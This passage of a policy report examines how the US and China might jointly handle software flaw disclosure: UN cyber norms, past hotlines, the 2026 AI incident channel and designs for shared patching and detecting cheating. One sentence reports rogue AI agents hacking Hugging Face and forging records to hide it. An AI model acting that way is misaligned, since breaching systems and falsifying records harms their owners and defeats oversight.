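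CNCERT/CC published a technical analysis with a timeline and descriptions of the tools. The team said some of the tools resembled an NSA hacking system that the Shadow Brokers had leaked in 2017. The resemblance is a reasonable clue, but anyone could have copied the leaked system. The NSA neither confirmed nor denied the accusation. China's case, like the American one over Volt Typhoon, involves hidden access to a critical system, no known damage, and evidence that outsiders can only partly check. Beijing also had its response team make the accusation, which is hard to reconcile with the 2021 advice against politicising such teams.

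CNCERT/CC's analysis also mentions Operation Triangulation, an iPhone spying campaign that the Russian company Kaspersky discovered on its own employees' phones and made public in 2023. Kaspersky reported the flaws to Apple, which patched them for all its users. If the Chinese account is right, a Russian company helped an American one fix flaws that American spies had been using in China. Under 13(j), states should encourage this kind of reporting, although Kaspersky had its own reasons to want the flaws fixed.

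Iran made a more serious charge against the United States at the July 2026 session. It said that during the American and Israeli military attacks of February 2026, its infrastructure had suffered more than 100 cyberattacks a day, including on banks, telecommunications and fuel distribution. Its statement included no technical evidence. The American delegate did not deny the charge and said it was good that Iran had noticed that the cyber domain was changing. Whether such attacks break 13(f) depends on the law of war, because the norm covers only activity contrary to international law.

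### Russia and the demand for proof

The Ukrainian blackout of December 2015 is easier to judge, because the attackers did what 13(f) describes. They took remote control of equipment at three electricity companies and switched off the power for several hours. American investigators who visited Ukraine published an account of the method in early 2016. In October 2020 the US Justice Department charged six officers of Russia's military intelligence agency over this and other attacks, naming them and describing what each had allegedly done. Russia denies involvement, and no court has tested the evidence, because the US cannot arrest the officers.

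A newer dispute shows governments using the UN texts against each other. On July 13, 2026, a week before the Global Mechanism met, the EU imposed sanctions over Russian cyber activity. Several delegations then criticised Russia during the session's debate on threats. Russia's delegate replied that UN members had agreed accusations against states should be substantiated. The delegate said the accusers had offered no evidence in public or in private and had not used the contact directory.

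France and Germany later disputed this. France, which accuses the FSB of attacking it for more than ten years, said it had exhausted the appropriate channels. Germany said it had raised the matter directly with Russia. It also said some of the operations in Europe could have done catastrophic damage to electricity networks or hydroelectric dams. Poland then said its water treatment plants had been among the targets.

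The UN experts wrote in 2021 that accusations should be substantiated, but they did not say the accuser must publish its proof. Publishing all the evidence would show the hackers how they were caught. Russia's objection serves its own interests, but it also points to a real weakness, which is that no neutral body can examine secret evidence and give an opinion.

### Are broken norms worth anything?

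Sceptics can point out that the governments that wrote the norms accuse one another of breaking them, and that the UN has no means of punishing a government that does. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, wrote that technology and great-power rivalry had moved faster than the effort to agree on norms. Hospitals still need to patch their servers, even though norm 13(f) covers them.

Defenders of the norms can point to the way governments argue, though this is weak evidence of restraint because a government can hack in secret and deny it with little consequence. China denies preparing to sabotage American water systems and does not claim a right to do so. Russia quotes UN language when it demands evidence. Smaller states use the norms too, and Oman's delegate said in July that his country had built its national cybersecurity policy around all eleven. Public acceptance of the norms gives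 victims an agreed basis for complaint and makes an open breach slightly more embarrassing.

Most of the well-known accusations concern 13(f), which is a prohibition. We know much less about how well states keep the norms on helping one another, because a blackout makes the news, while people outside a government may not notice when it fails to pass on a remedy. The accusations over power grids therefore show that 13(f) offers poor protection, but they don't show that governments would ignore an agreed procedure for sharing patches they also need.

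Such a procedure could use language that American and Chinese experts have already accepted. In 2021 they agreed, for example, that a state can acknowledge a warning about an attack from its territory without accepting that the warning is correct, and that the warning does not in itself make the state responsible for the attack. CNCERT/CC could then answer an American message about a hijacked server in Sichuan without seeming to admit that China was behind the attack. The two governments would still have to write two rules that 13(j) lacks: how many days a government official may hold a flaw before telling the maker, and whether that government's spies may use it before the patch is out.

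## What have rival governments agreed about cyber and AI incidents?

The United States has agreed with Russia and China to exchange information about cyberattacks, and in September 2026 it agreed with China to set up a channel for AI incidents. None of the published texts requires a government to tell its rival about an unpatched flaw. The older agreements were useful at times but lapsed, mostly when relations broke down over something else.

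### The US–Russian lines of 2013

On June 17, 2013, Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin announced three ways for their governments to communicate about cyber incidents:

1. The two national response teams would regularly exchange technical information about malware and other signs of attack that seemed to come from each other's territory.
2. Either government could send formal questions about a serious incident through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the two countries had agreed in 1987 to set up for notices about missiles. Staff are on duty around the clock, at the State Department in Washington and the defence ministry in Moscow.
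3. The White House's cybersecurity coordinator and the deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council got a secure telephone line for use in a crisis.

The exchange between response teams came closest to joint repair. An engineer can often tell from a malware sample which flaw it uses, so one team could have learned of a zero-day from the other once attackers were already using it. But neither government had to disclose a flaw that only its own spies knew about.

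A working group was supposed to develop the measures further, but the United States suspended it in the spring of 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea. The lines stayed open. On October 31, 2016, eight days before the presidential election, the Obama administration used the nuclear centres' link to warn Russia against interfering in the vote. Russia's reply was reportedly noncommittal. Sergei Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, said in 2019 that the exchange continued until January 2017 and that Washington had refused to let Moscow publish it. American officials saw no attack on the vote count on election day, but nobody outside Russia knows whether Russia had planned one.

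Contacts revived in June 2021, when Joe Biden met Putin in Geneva and gave him a list of 16 kinds of critical infrastructure that hackers should leave alone. Experts from both governments then discussed the ransomware gangs working from Russia. In January 2022 Russia's FSB arrested members of the REvil gang and said it had acted at the US government's request. Six weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine. In April a Russian Security Council official said the Americans had closed the channel.

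The arrests show that Moscow could act on an American request when it wanted to. No public record shows that information sent over the lines led to a patch.

### What Obama and Xi promised in 2015

Obama and Xi Jinping announced a broader agreement in Washington on September 25, 2015. Each government promised to respond in a timely way when the other asked for information or help with malicious cyber activity, and to investigate and curb attacks from its own territory as far as its laws allowed. These commitments are much the same as UN norm 13(h), but they weren't limited to attacks on critical infrastructure.

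The other main promise was that neither government would steal trade secrets or other business information, or knowingly support such theft, to give its own companies a competitive advantage. People often remember it as broader than that. If Chinese intelligence used the Pixfold flaw to copy a drug company's trial data from the Ohio hospital and gave it to a Chinese competitor, that would break the promise. It would not break the promise to copy the patients' records to look for American officials with embarrassing illnesses. The United States did not want to ban ordinary spying, which it also does.

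The two sides set up a more elaborate system than Washington and Moscow had. Ministers were to meet twice a year and review how quickly and how well each side had answered the other's requests. They also planned a hotline for requests that got stuck. The ministers met three times, in December 2015, June 2016 and December 2016, and officials held a practice exercise.

An early case showed the limits of this arrangement. In 2015 the US government discovered that hackers had stolen personal records of about 22 million people from its personnel office, and American officials privately blamed the Chinese state. Around the time of the first meeting, China said its investigation had found that the theft was an ordinary crime, and *The Washington Post* reported that China had arrested some hackers. The US government had no good way to check China's account.

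In October 2017 the Trump administration moved the work into a new dialogue on law enforcement and cybersecurity. Both sides reaffirmed the 2015 promises there, but the dialogue met only once before it lapsed.

### Did Chinese hacking fall because of the agreement?

Chinese intrusions into companies fell sharply, but mostly before the agreement. In June 2016 the American security company FireEye reported 262 break-ins since early 2013 by 72 groups that it suspected of working from China, including 182 at American organisations. Active break-ins fell from more than 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than ten in the spring of 2016. FireEye dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi made their promises.

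That timing suits other explanations better. In May 2014 the US Justice Department had charged five Chinese army officers with hacking American companies. Xi was also reorganising the army and prosecuting corruption, which made it riskier for officers to steal secrets for companies on the side. In the weeks before the summit, the Obama administration signalled that it was preparing sanctions on Chinese companies that had profited from theft, which probably helps explain why Beijing signed.

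Some of the fall may also be because hackers hid better, since FireEye could count only the intrusions it or others had noticed. As the army did less of this work, the Ministry of State Security and its contractors did more, and they were generally more careful. CrowdStrike, another American security company, said it had blocked Chinese attempts to hack seven technology and drug companies in the three weeks after the agreement.

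The agreement may still have reduced Chinese hacking for a time. Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said in November 2018 that Chinese hacking had dropped dramatically after 2015 but that China had since gone well beyond what the two countries had agreed. The next month the Justice Department charged two men it linked to China's Ministry of State Security with stealing from companies around the world by breaking into the firms that ran their computers. China denied the charges. By then the two countries were in a trade war, and Washington had less to offer in return for restraint.

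The 2015 agreement is moderately encouraging for joint repair. It suggests that Beijing will accept a limit on hacking when it faces specific consequences and can keep spying for other purposes. A promise not to exploit a flaw during its repair would be more demanding, because it would also restrict ordinary spying.

### Why the hotlines failed

Beijing chose not to answer several American calls during crises. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson and Koh's preview of research at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, lists the main cases. China did not answer the Beijing–Washington hotline in 1999, after American aircraft bombed its embassy in Belgrade, or in 2001, after an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan Island.

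The two defence ministries have a separate telephone link. China did not use it when Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, or when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023. China never formally suspended the link, but it cancelled several military talks in retaliation for Pelosi's visit. Karson and Koh regard its silence on the link as part of the same protest.

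Leaving a crisis call unanswered is an easy way to protest, and it gives China's leaders time to agree on what happened. A Chinese officer who answers before then risks contradicting the Party's eventual account. Chinese officials have also sometimes objected that reliable crisis lines would encourage American ships and aircraft to take more risks near China.

The defence link is also slow, because either side must give 48 hours' notice of a call. The CVE numbers for PHP2Shell began to circulate at about 15:00 UTC on October 20, 2026. If an American official had asked for a call then, it would have taken place 25 hours after the coordinated patch came out.

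A planned repair leaves more time. The Pixfold volunteers had a finished patch a week before they published it, and a two-day delay would still have left openEuler five days to prepare. Response teams could handle this by email, without a telephone line between defence ministries. Karson and Koh would likewise have civilian agencies run an AI channel and exchange regular messages between emergencies to keep staff in practice.

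### From Geneva to Beijing

The US and Chinese governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, a newsletter post by a participant in unofficial US–Chinese exchanges, the Americans spoke mostly about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese mostly about American restrictions on their industry. Some on the American side complained that Beijing had sent diplomats and general policy officials who didn't engage with the risks of advanced models. No second round followed for two years.

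The author thinks Mythos changed this. If Chinese companies are months away from a similar model, Washington can't keep such tools from criminals by controlling only American companies. On April 24, 2026, a US Treasury official said that AI would be on the agenda when Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing.

They met there in mid-May, and the two governments gave different accounts. The White House's summary of what was achieved, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers Boeing aircraft, beef, poultry and rare earths but does not mention AI. A few days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said the two leaders had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did say publicly that he expected discussions within four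 to eight weeks on a "protocol" to keep powerful models from non-state groups, and Trump mentioned guardrails.

### What Washington proposed in September

By early September, the American proposals had come closer to the subject of software flaws. The United States wanted to discuss cooperation on monitoring cyberattacks directed by AI, according to a Reuters source cited in The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*. It had also raised the idea of asking American and Chinese AI laboratories to "police themselves" and share information to prevent such attacks. Laboratories that did this might well tell each other about flaws, since the surest way to stop an attack on a program is to fix the program.

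The same source said Washington was worried about a future Chinese model as capable as Mythos and also wanted to raise distillation, the practice of training one model on another's output. In June Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's Fable to help make its K3 model.

On September 20, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Xinhua's report of the meeting mentioned only issues "relating to AI" (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*). The two sides kept chip export controls out of the talks, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal.

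It accepted at least the outline within a week. Xi was in Washington from September 23 to 25, and both governments then announced a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents. The White House published the American version in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Xinhua published the Chinese version in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), which lists AI seventh of eight items. The published outcomes include neither self-policing by laboratories nor joint monitoring of attacks.

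Beijing also announced that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The memorandum may matter more than the AI channel if an attack on a power grid ever looks like the start of a war. However, ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the Chinese statement gave few details.

### Shenzhen, and two accounts of it

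Bessent described the dialogue's purpose most fully in a speech in New York on November 10. He said it should guard against shared risks and prevent a misunderstanding between the two systems, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgment in charge. He said they had also agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents.

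Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The table compares the American and Chinese accounts of the three summits.

| Summit | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | AI absent from the White House summary | The two governments will hold a dialogue on AI |
| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November; a channel for "SI incidents" | An "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November; a channel for "AI incidents" |
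| Shenzhen, November | Humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Bessent) | The two countries should guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control (Xi) |

The two governments' different names for AI are probably harmless. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", a term Trump prefers because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, according to *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026). Beijing kept writing "AI". In the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, carried in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), "super intelligence" appears only in Trump's remarks.

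A more important difference between the accounts of Shenzhen concerns military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC the presidents had agreed AI should not take major military action on its own, and that he counted this among the trip's main achievements. Xinhua reported only a general remark by Xi about human control, without connecting it to the military. The only new agreement in its account is to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship. Beijing may accept Bessent's version, since Xi and Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Still, if the two governments describe a simple principle this differently, they will need to word a rule about software flaws much more carefully.

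It is also unclear whether the channel exists yet. On October 3, a week after both governments announced it, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) still described it as something the United States would propose. Neither Xinhua's account of Shenzhen nor Reuters's report of Bessent's remarks afterwards mentions the channel.

### Chips and accusations

Both governments made cooperation harder throughout these months. Bessent, who was leading the talks for Washington, said in early September that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). China's minister of state security named Mythos as a threat to Chinese infrastructure the same month. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips,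 including chips in foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

After the meeting, Bessent said American laboratories had to stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. If attackers are using these models, the two countries have more reason to warn each other. But an American official who believes Bessent will also hesitate to send China details of a flaw that such a model could exploit within hours.

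Chinese analysts have their own reasons for caution, according to Geopolitechs. Many doubt that Washington wants mutual safety while it tightens limits on chips, and some expect Congress or the next president to undo whatever this president agrees to. Others worry that joint tests of AI models would let American intelligence see inside Chinese companies. A deal between only the two powers could undercut Beijing's claim to speak for developing countries at the UN. That last worry applies less to repairs that end in a public patch.

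Washington has also set a limit on the dialogue, which Kratsios said must not drift toward "global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). A narrow exchange about flaws in shared software would fit within that limit more easily than common rules for AI models.

Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Reuters expects them to address tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce there. The United States, the host, has urged G20 members to take a hands-off approach to regulating AI, so the wider summit is unlikely to produce new commitments on software flaws. The two presidents could still name the people who will run the channel.

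### Who answers, and when should they call?

The September 2026 texts name no agency on either side, and nobody has said publicly who the contacts are. By contrast, in 2013 Washington and Moscow named the offices at each end of every communication line, and in 2015 Washington and Beijing named the ministries involved and said how often they would meet. Bessent and He, who handled the talks in New York, are economic officials, and neither has a staff that repairs software. If a warning went to the US Treasury, someone there would have to pass it to CISA or CERT/CC before it could help, say, a hospital.

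The texts also don't define an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that it was unclear which events would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. Bessent's standard in September was an effect on national security, and by November he was speaking of "serious incidents". It is hard to say whether either description would have required Washington to tell Beijing about the attack in July, when nearly 700 rogue agents built on OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face and forged records to hide what they had done.

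A newly discovered flaw fits even less well. When an AI company's model finds the mistake in Pixfold on January 11, it has done what its owner asked and nobody has been harmed. Karson and Koh define an AI incident as a malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour that endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. By that definition, the Chinese government would hear about the flaw only after someone had used AI to exploit it. The two governments may choose a wider definition, but they have not published one.

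The United States has already had one chance to use its new channel with China, when American laboratories found weaknesses in widely used encryption. There is no public sign that it used the channel to tell China about them.

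## Which joint arrangement could work, and how could each side cheat?

The United States and China could most easily agree to publish each patch at a set hour and to give the other side's software makers about a week's notice of the finished fix. A government would gain little by misusing that notice. No arrangement can prove that a government has not kept a flaw for its spies, so the two countries should prefer arrangements that leave little to gain from secret cheating.

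The table compares six designs that combine existing practice with ideas from published proposals. Neither government has offered any of them in this form. The judgements about cheating are inferences, because rival states have never run such a scheme.

| Design | What crosses the border, and to whom | What a cheat gains | How cheating would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public release at an agreed hour | A date and time, then the patch, to everyone | A few hours' start on its own repairs | One side's update appears early |
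| Advance notice through software makers | The finished patch, to makers that ship the code | A means of attack until publication | Attacks before the patch is public |
| Notices between response teams, for shared open-source code only | The finished patch, to CISA or CNCERT/CC | The same, held directly by a government body | Early attacks, or makers who never hear from their own team |
| Neutral clearinghouse | Reports of unpatched flaws, to its staff | Perhaps the whole collection, through a spy or a break-in | Attacks on several unpublished flaws at once |
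| Reciprocal delay before releasing a powerful model | A release date and perhaps test results, to the other government | Secret use of the model, or a commercial lead | An early release is obvious, but secret use may never show |
| Shared fund for maintainers | Money, to open-source projects | Free repairs, or a paid maintainer who plants a flaw | Missing payments, or a suspicious change in public code |

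### Pixfold on a 45-day timetable

Suppose an American AI company reports the Pixfold flaw to the two volunteers on day 0. They have a fix on day 30 and publish it on day 45. Attackers can turn the published fix into an attack within a day, so any server without the update is exposed from day 46. Attackers may need even less time. The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026), an account of a panel discussion, says AI has cut the time between finding a flaw and having a working attack to seconds.

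The other delays come from the original example. Red Hat gets the patch early, as it does now, and releases its update on day 45. openEuler needs seven days to release its update after it first sees the fix. Ohio installs Red Hat's update five days after its release, and Sichuan installs openEuler's 12 days after its release.

If openEuler gets no notice, its update comes out on day 52 and Sichuan installs it on day 64, after 18 days of exposure. The last two columns of the next table show how many days each government could hold the flaw before publication because of the arrangement.

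| Arrangement | Ohio exposed | Sichuan exposed | Beijing could misuse the notice | Washington could misuse the notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public release on day 45, no notice | 4 days | 18 days | 0 | 0 |
| Patch to openEuler on day 30 | 4 days | 11 days | up to 15 days | 0 |
| Patch to openEuler on day 38 | 4 days | 11 days | up to 7 days | 0 |
| Patch from CISA to CNCERT/CC on day 37, and to openEuler a day later | 4 days | 11 days | up to 8 days | up to 8 days |
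| Neutral clearinghouse prepares openEuler's update itself | 4 days | 12 days | 0, or up to 45 if it leaks | 0, or up to 45 if it leaks |

Notice on day 30 doesn't help Sichuan any more than notice on day 38, because openEuler can't publish before day 45 in either case. The extra eight days give openEuler spare time if its tests go badly, but they also give Chinese intelligence twice as long to use the flaw.

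An even shorter notice could prevent China's two-day reporting rule from giving Beijing a head start. If openEuler received the patch on day 43, it could report to the ministry on day 45, when the patch became public. Its update would come out on day 50, and Sichuan would be exposed for 16 days, which saves only two days.

Both governments may learn much more from their own companies, and this doesn't depend on an agreement with the other side. If the American finder told Gold Eagle on day 0, US agencies could know about the flaw for 45 days. If a Chinese company found it in a product it sells, the ministry would know by day 2 and could have that knowledge for 43 days.

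Faster installation would help Sichuan as much as notice does. If CNCERT/CC got hospitals to install updates within five days, as Ohio does, Sichuan's exposure would fall from 18 days to 11 without notice and to 4 with it. Real delays can be far longer. Brundage reports in *Operation Patchlight*, a 2025 plan for repairing American software, that hospitals take an average of 491 days to apply critical security updates to their equipment, so a week's notice would make almost no difference to their exposure.

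### Publishing at an agreed hour

Public release at an agreed hour needs no change in either country's law. It would also fix the small problem that release times now suit one side of the world. The PHP2Shell patch came out at 10 a.m. in Ohio and 10 p.m. in Beijing. If openEuler's managers knew the hour in advance, they could have engineers at work when the patch appeared. The two countries could also alternate, so that each had some releases in its own morning.

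A fixed date also pressures makers to finish. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper about reporting flaws in AI systems, cites earlier research showing that companies patch much faster when outsiders disclose flaws.

The announcement should not name the software. Chainguard found the PHP flaw in one night once it knew which program to search, and a spy agency could do the same if it knew to expect a patch for an image library. "A serious update for Linux servers at 08:00 on Tuesday" would be enough for a hospital to set aside time to install it.

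### Makers or response teams?

Notice through software makers is the easier of the two arrangements to start, because American export rules already let a company report a flaw to those who will repair it. Huawei would need a licence or a clear statement from the Commerce Department that its existing authorisation applies. Chinese rules let a Chinese finder report a flaw to the volunteers, since they are the library's providers, and probably to Red Hat, since it ships the library.

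Beijing could reduce misuse by letting makers of products with flaws under an international embargo hold back the report they must file within two days, or by forbidding CNCERT/CC to pass such reports to the Ministry of State Security. It has little reason to do either just because the United States asks, but it might in return for a published American rule barring the NSA from using flaws shared through the same arrangement.

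Response teams can contact hospitals, which makers can't. But both governments then hold every notice, so each has to trust the other's team as well as its companies. The teams could reduce the risk by agreeing on a public list of open-source packages that appear in both openEuler and Red Hat's Linux, and exchanging notices only about those. Neither would learn about weaknesses in equipment that only the other country uses, and a state that attacked through a listed package would know that its own hospitals ran it too.

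This design needs more legal work. China would have to authorise CNCERT/CC to send unpublished flaws abroad, and the Commerce Department would have to confirm that CNCERT/CC counts as a body that coordinates repair. The White House would also need to forbid agencies from using flaws that foreign governments report.

### A clearinghouse on neutral ground

The Eclipse Foundation's *We All Depend on Open Source* makes the most detailed case for neutral custody of unpatched flaws. The foundation, which supports open-source projects, wrote it about three weeks after the American export-control order of June 2026 cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models. It objected to a new repository of open-source flaws because it expected the repository to fall under American jurisdiction. It called instead for regional bodies that work under shared rules, a binding promise that no country's export order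 can cut defenders off from AI security tools, and international control over flaws whose details are still withheld from the public.

Precedents for a joint institution include the treaty system for radio, which dates from 1906, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which the United States started but governments put in Vienna and run jointly. These are weaker models for keeping secrets, because a list of unpatched flaws shows how to break into systems, while a register of radio frequencies contains nothing that anyone could use as a weapon. Regional bodies would at least limit the damage from a theft, since a thief who got into one would find only some of the flaws.

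Gold Eagle could hardly play this role for China. The Record reported that it is based in the US Treasury and has Pentagon support.

Putting the clearinghouse in a neutral country doesn't get round China's two-day rule either, because openEuler would have to report any warning it received to Beijing. The clearinghouse's own engineers could prepare openEuler's update instead, though none of the proposals discussed here includes this. openEuler's code is public, so they could adapt and test the patch in Geneva, say, and hand it over at the moment of publication. No Chinese company would have anything to report before then. If openEuler took one day to check the result, Sichuan would be exposed for 12 days, only one more than with a week's notice.

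But the clearinghouse would know about the flaw from day 0. A single disloyal employee could give a government 45 days' access to it and to hundreds of others. A treaty would have to exempt the clearinghouse from the host country's searches and secret orders. China would have to lift its ban on sending unpublished flaws to foreign organisations. American companies would want protection from lawsuits, and the 2015 law that gives it was due to expire on September 30, 2026 unless Congress renewed it, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*.

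Such a body would also need engineers to repair flaws more than scanners to find them. A CyberScoop article about the American clearinghouse argues that finding more flaws doesn't improve security if nobody can get them repaired.

### Delaying a model so that defenders can catch up

Instead of sharing flaws, governments could slow down the tools that find them. China Books Review's *Before parity*, written before the Beijing summit of May 2026, suggests that when a new model passes a defined level of capability, defenders should get time to catch up. China would promise the same restraint if one of its models overtook America's.

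The United States already has the start of a delay. The June 2026 executive order encourages developers of the most capable models to give the government up to 30 days' access before release, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Thirty days is too short for Pixfold. If the new model found the flaw on the first day of the delay, the volunteers would finish their fix on the last day, and Sichuan would install it 34 days after the model came out. The wider backlog is much worse. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source projects and knew of patches for 629.

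Beijing also could not check whether an American model had reached the level that triggers the delay, because Washington keeps its test for dangerous cyber capabilities classified. The rules are lopsided too, since the American review exempts Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). A delay matters most for such models because their makers can't take them back after release.

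Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* gives a more hopeful view. It says China is moving towards keeping its most capable models closed and limiting them to approved users, and that its existing review of AI services could easily enforce this. The US Congress would probably have to pass a law to make the delay binding, since developers now take part voluntarily.

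A delay would probably help defenders if they had the model and attackers did not. But intelligence agencies take part in the American evaluation, so they could use the same weeks to look for flaws for their own use. Meanwhile, Chinese hospitals would benefit only from whatever patches American defenders published.

*Before parity* proposes a solution to that last problem. In return for Chinese restraint, Anthropic's engineers would use Mythos to test the code of selected Chinese companies, with a cap on the amount of testing. Washington would keep control of the model, but Beijing would have to let an American company look for flaws in the software of some of its most important firms. Beijing would probably prefer to use a weaker model of its own.

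### Paying maintainers together

Under a shared fund, both countries would pay into a foundation, which would hire people to check reports of flaws and write patches for software such as Pixfold. The foundation would send no information about flaws to either government. The payments and the patches would be public, so each side could see what it was getting.

Brundage's plan gives an idea of the scale, although it covers only the United States and predates Mythos. It asks for $1.4 billion for open-source security through 2027 and another $1 billion for tools that help critical infrastructure operators. A joint fund could start with far less. For example, a third maintainer for Pixfold would cost about one engineer's salary.

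A government could cheat by using the fund to place its own agent in a project. Something similar has happened without a fund. A contributor calling himself Jia Tan spent more than two years earning the trust of the exhausted maintainer of xz, a compression library found in most versions of Linux, and then added a backdoor. A Microsoft engineer discovered it in 2024 while investigating slow logins. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was. A fund could require two people from different countries to approve every change, but this would help only if both read the code carefully. Paying maintainers well would also reduce their need to accept help from strangers.

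Congress would have to approve the American share, and the fund would need a US Treasury licence to pay anyone at a sanctioned company. Many American politicians would object to paying for China's repairs, even though the same patches protect American hospitals.

### Nobody can prove that a flaw was not kept

Inspectors can count missiles, but they cannot confirm that an agency has given up its knowledge of a flaw. The agency can delete one copy of the details in front of witnesses and keep another. Even if foreign inspectors searched every computer it owned, someone on its staff could remember which line of Pixfold's code was wrong.

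Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, wrote in Lawfare's *Thoughts on USG Candor to China on Cyber* that he had no idea how a state could credibly show limits on its hacking, "other than by allowing the adversary to live in one's networks". *AI Dialogue with China*, from R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues that when cheating is hard to detect, an agreement restrains the honest side and rewards the side that cheats. It therefore favours talks, voluntary norms and crisis lines over binding commitments.

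Some kinds of cheating would still leave traces. The three checks below all exist in some form, but any judgment of their value between rival states rests on reasoning rather than experience.

**Planted test flaws.** A cooperating company puts a deliberate mistake in a product that nobody uses. Someone reports it to CISA or CNCERT/CC, and the company counts the days until the team passes the report on. The company also runs the product on decoy servers and watches for attacks. An attack on a mistake that exists nowhere else would be strong evidence of a leak. The company must never put the mistake in shared code like Pixfold, where it could harm real hospitals.

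This would test how a team handles reports, but it would miss every flaw that an intelligence agency finds for itself. A careful agency would also ignore a product with no users.

A sender can also use decoys to watch for misuse of real notices. Suppose one side sends 20 notices a year, each 15 days before publication, and the chance that someone else finds a given flaw is 30% a year. The chance for any 15-day period is about 1.5%. Even if every such finder attacked, the chance of three or more early attacks in the year would be only 0.3%. A sender that saw three would have good reason to suspect a leak.

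AI weakens this test. If the chance of an independent discovery and attack rose to 10% in each 15-day period, a sender would see three or more early attacks by coincidence in about a third of years. Linux maintainers already receive reports of the same flaw from different people within days. Spies could also avoid the decoys by using a notice to attack only one carefully chosen ministry.

After each patch, a response team could publish a log showing when it heard of the flaw and when it told the maker. The maker could confirm these dates. Outsiders could match most Chinese entries to the international CVE record, because *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) found that 94% of the 2,099 flaws published in Chinese companies' products over a recent year had CVE numbers.

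A log would expose a team that regularly sat on other people's reports, but it would miss any flaw the team left out. Other organisations should hold copies of the log, because the Ministry of State Security has already altered awkward publication dates in its own database. *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) notes that records designed to reveal tampering are an established idea.

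**Time-stamped sealed commitments** let a government show later that it knew something on a given date without revealing it at the time. The government runs its report on a flaw through a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint, and publishes only the fingerprint. Nobody can work back from the fingerprint to the report. When the government releases the report after the patch, anyone can run it through the same function and see whether the fingerprints match. The government should add a long random number to the report before hashing it, or a rival could test guesses against the fingerprint.

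Anthropic publishes a ledger of this kind, with 7,349 entries by November 2. But its dates come from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed the fingerprint. Rival governments would need dates that neither could change, which they could get by sending each other new fingerprints every day.

A commitment proves that a government knew of a flaw by a certain date, but doesn't rule out that the government knew earlier. If CISA sealed the Pixfold report on day 37, Beijing could still suspect that the NSA had known for a year. Commitments would be more useful against a government that is caught using a flaw during the notice period and falsely claims that it had already found the flaw itself. If the claim were true and the government had agreed to seal everything it knew, it should be able to produce an older fingerprint.

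That agreement would have to cover the flaws in each government's stockpile, and the number of fingerprints would hint at the stockpile's size. Each side could add meaningless fingerprints to hide the total. A government could also leave a flaw out and hope nobody noticed. The omission would be exposed if someone later stole and published that government's tools, as happened to the NSA, but the harm might have been done years earlier.

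But a sender can react without proof. After several suspicious attacks, it could cut the notice from seven days to two, or stop sending notices for a while. Such a penalty suits uncertain evidence because an innocent partner loses only a few days of notice each time.

### Bargain, or just talk?

American experts disagree about whether the United States should negotiate with China over AI risks. Most of their proposals concern dangerous models in general and barely mention repairing software flaws.

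MacCarthy and Schonander want regular meetings of technical experts who share methods and ask for nothing in return. Either side might also promise to call the other between meetings if something urgent happened. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) takes a similar view, which he calls "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce risks for its own security, whatever the other did. Talks would help each side learn what the other understood and was doing without having to trust its promises, and any binding agreements would be a bonus.

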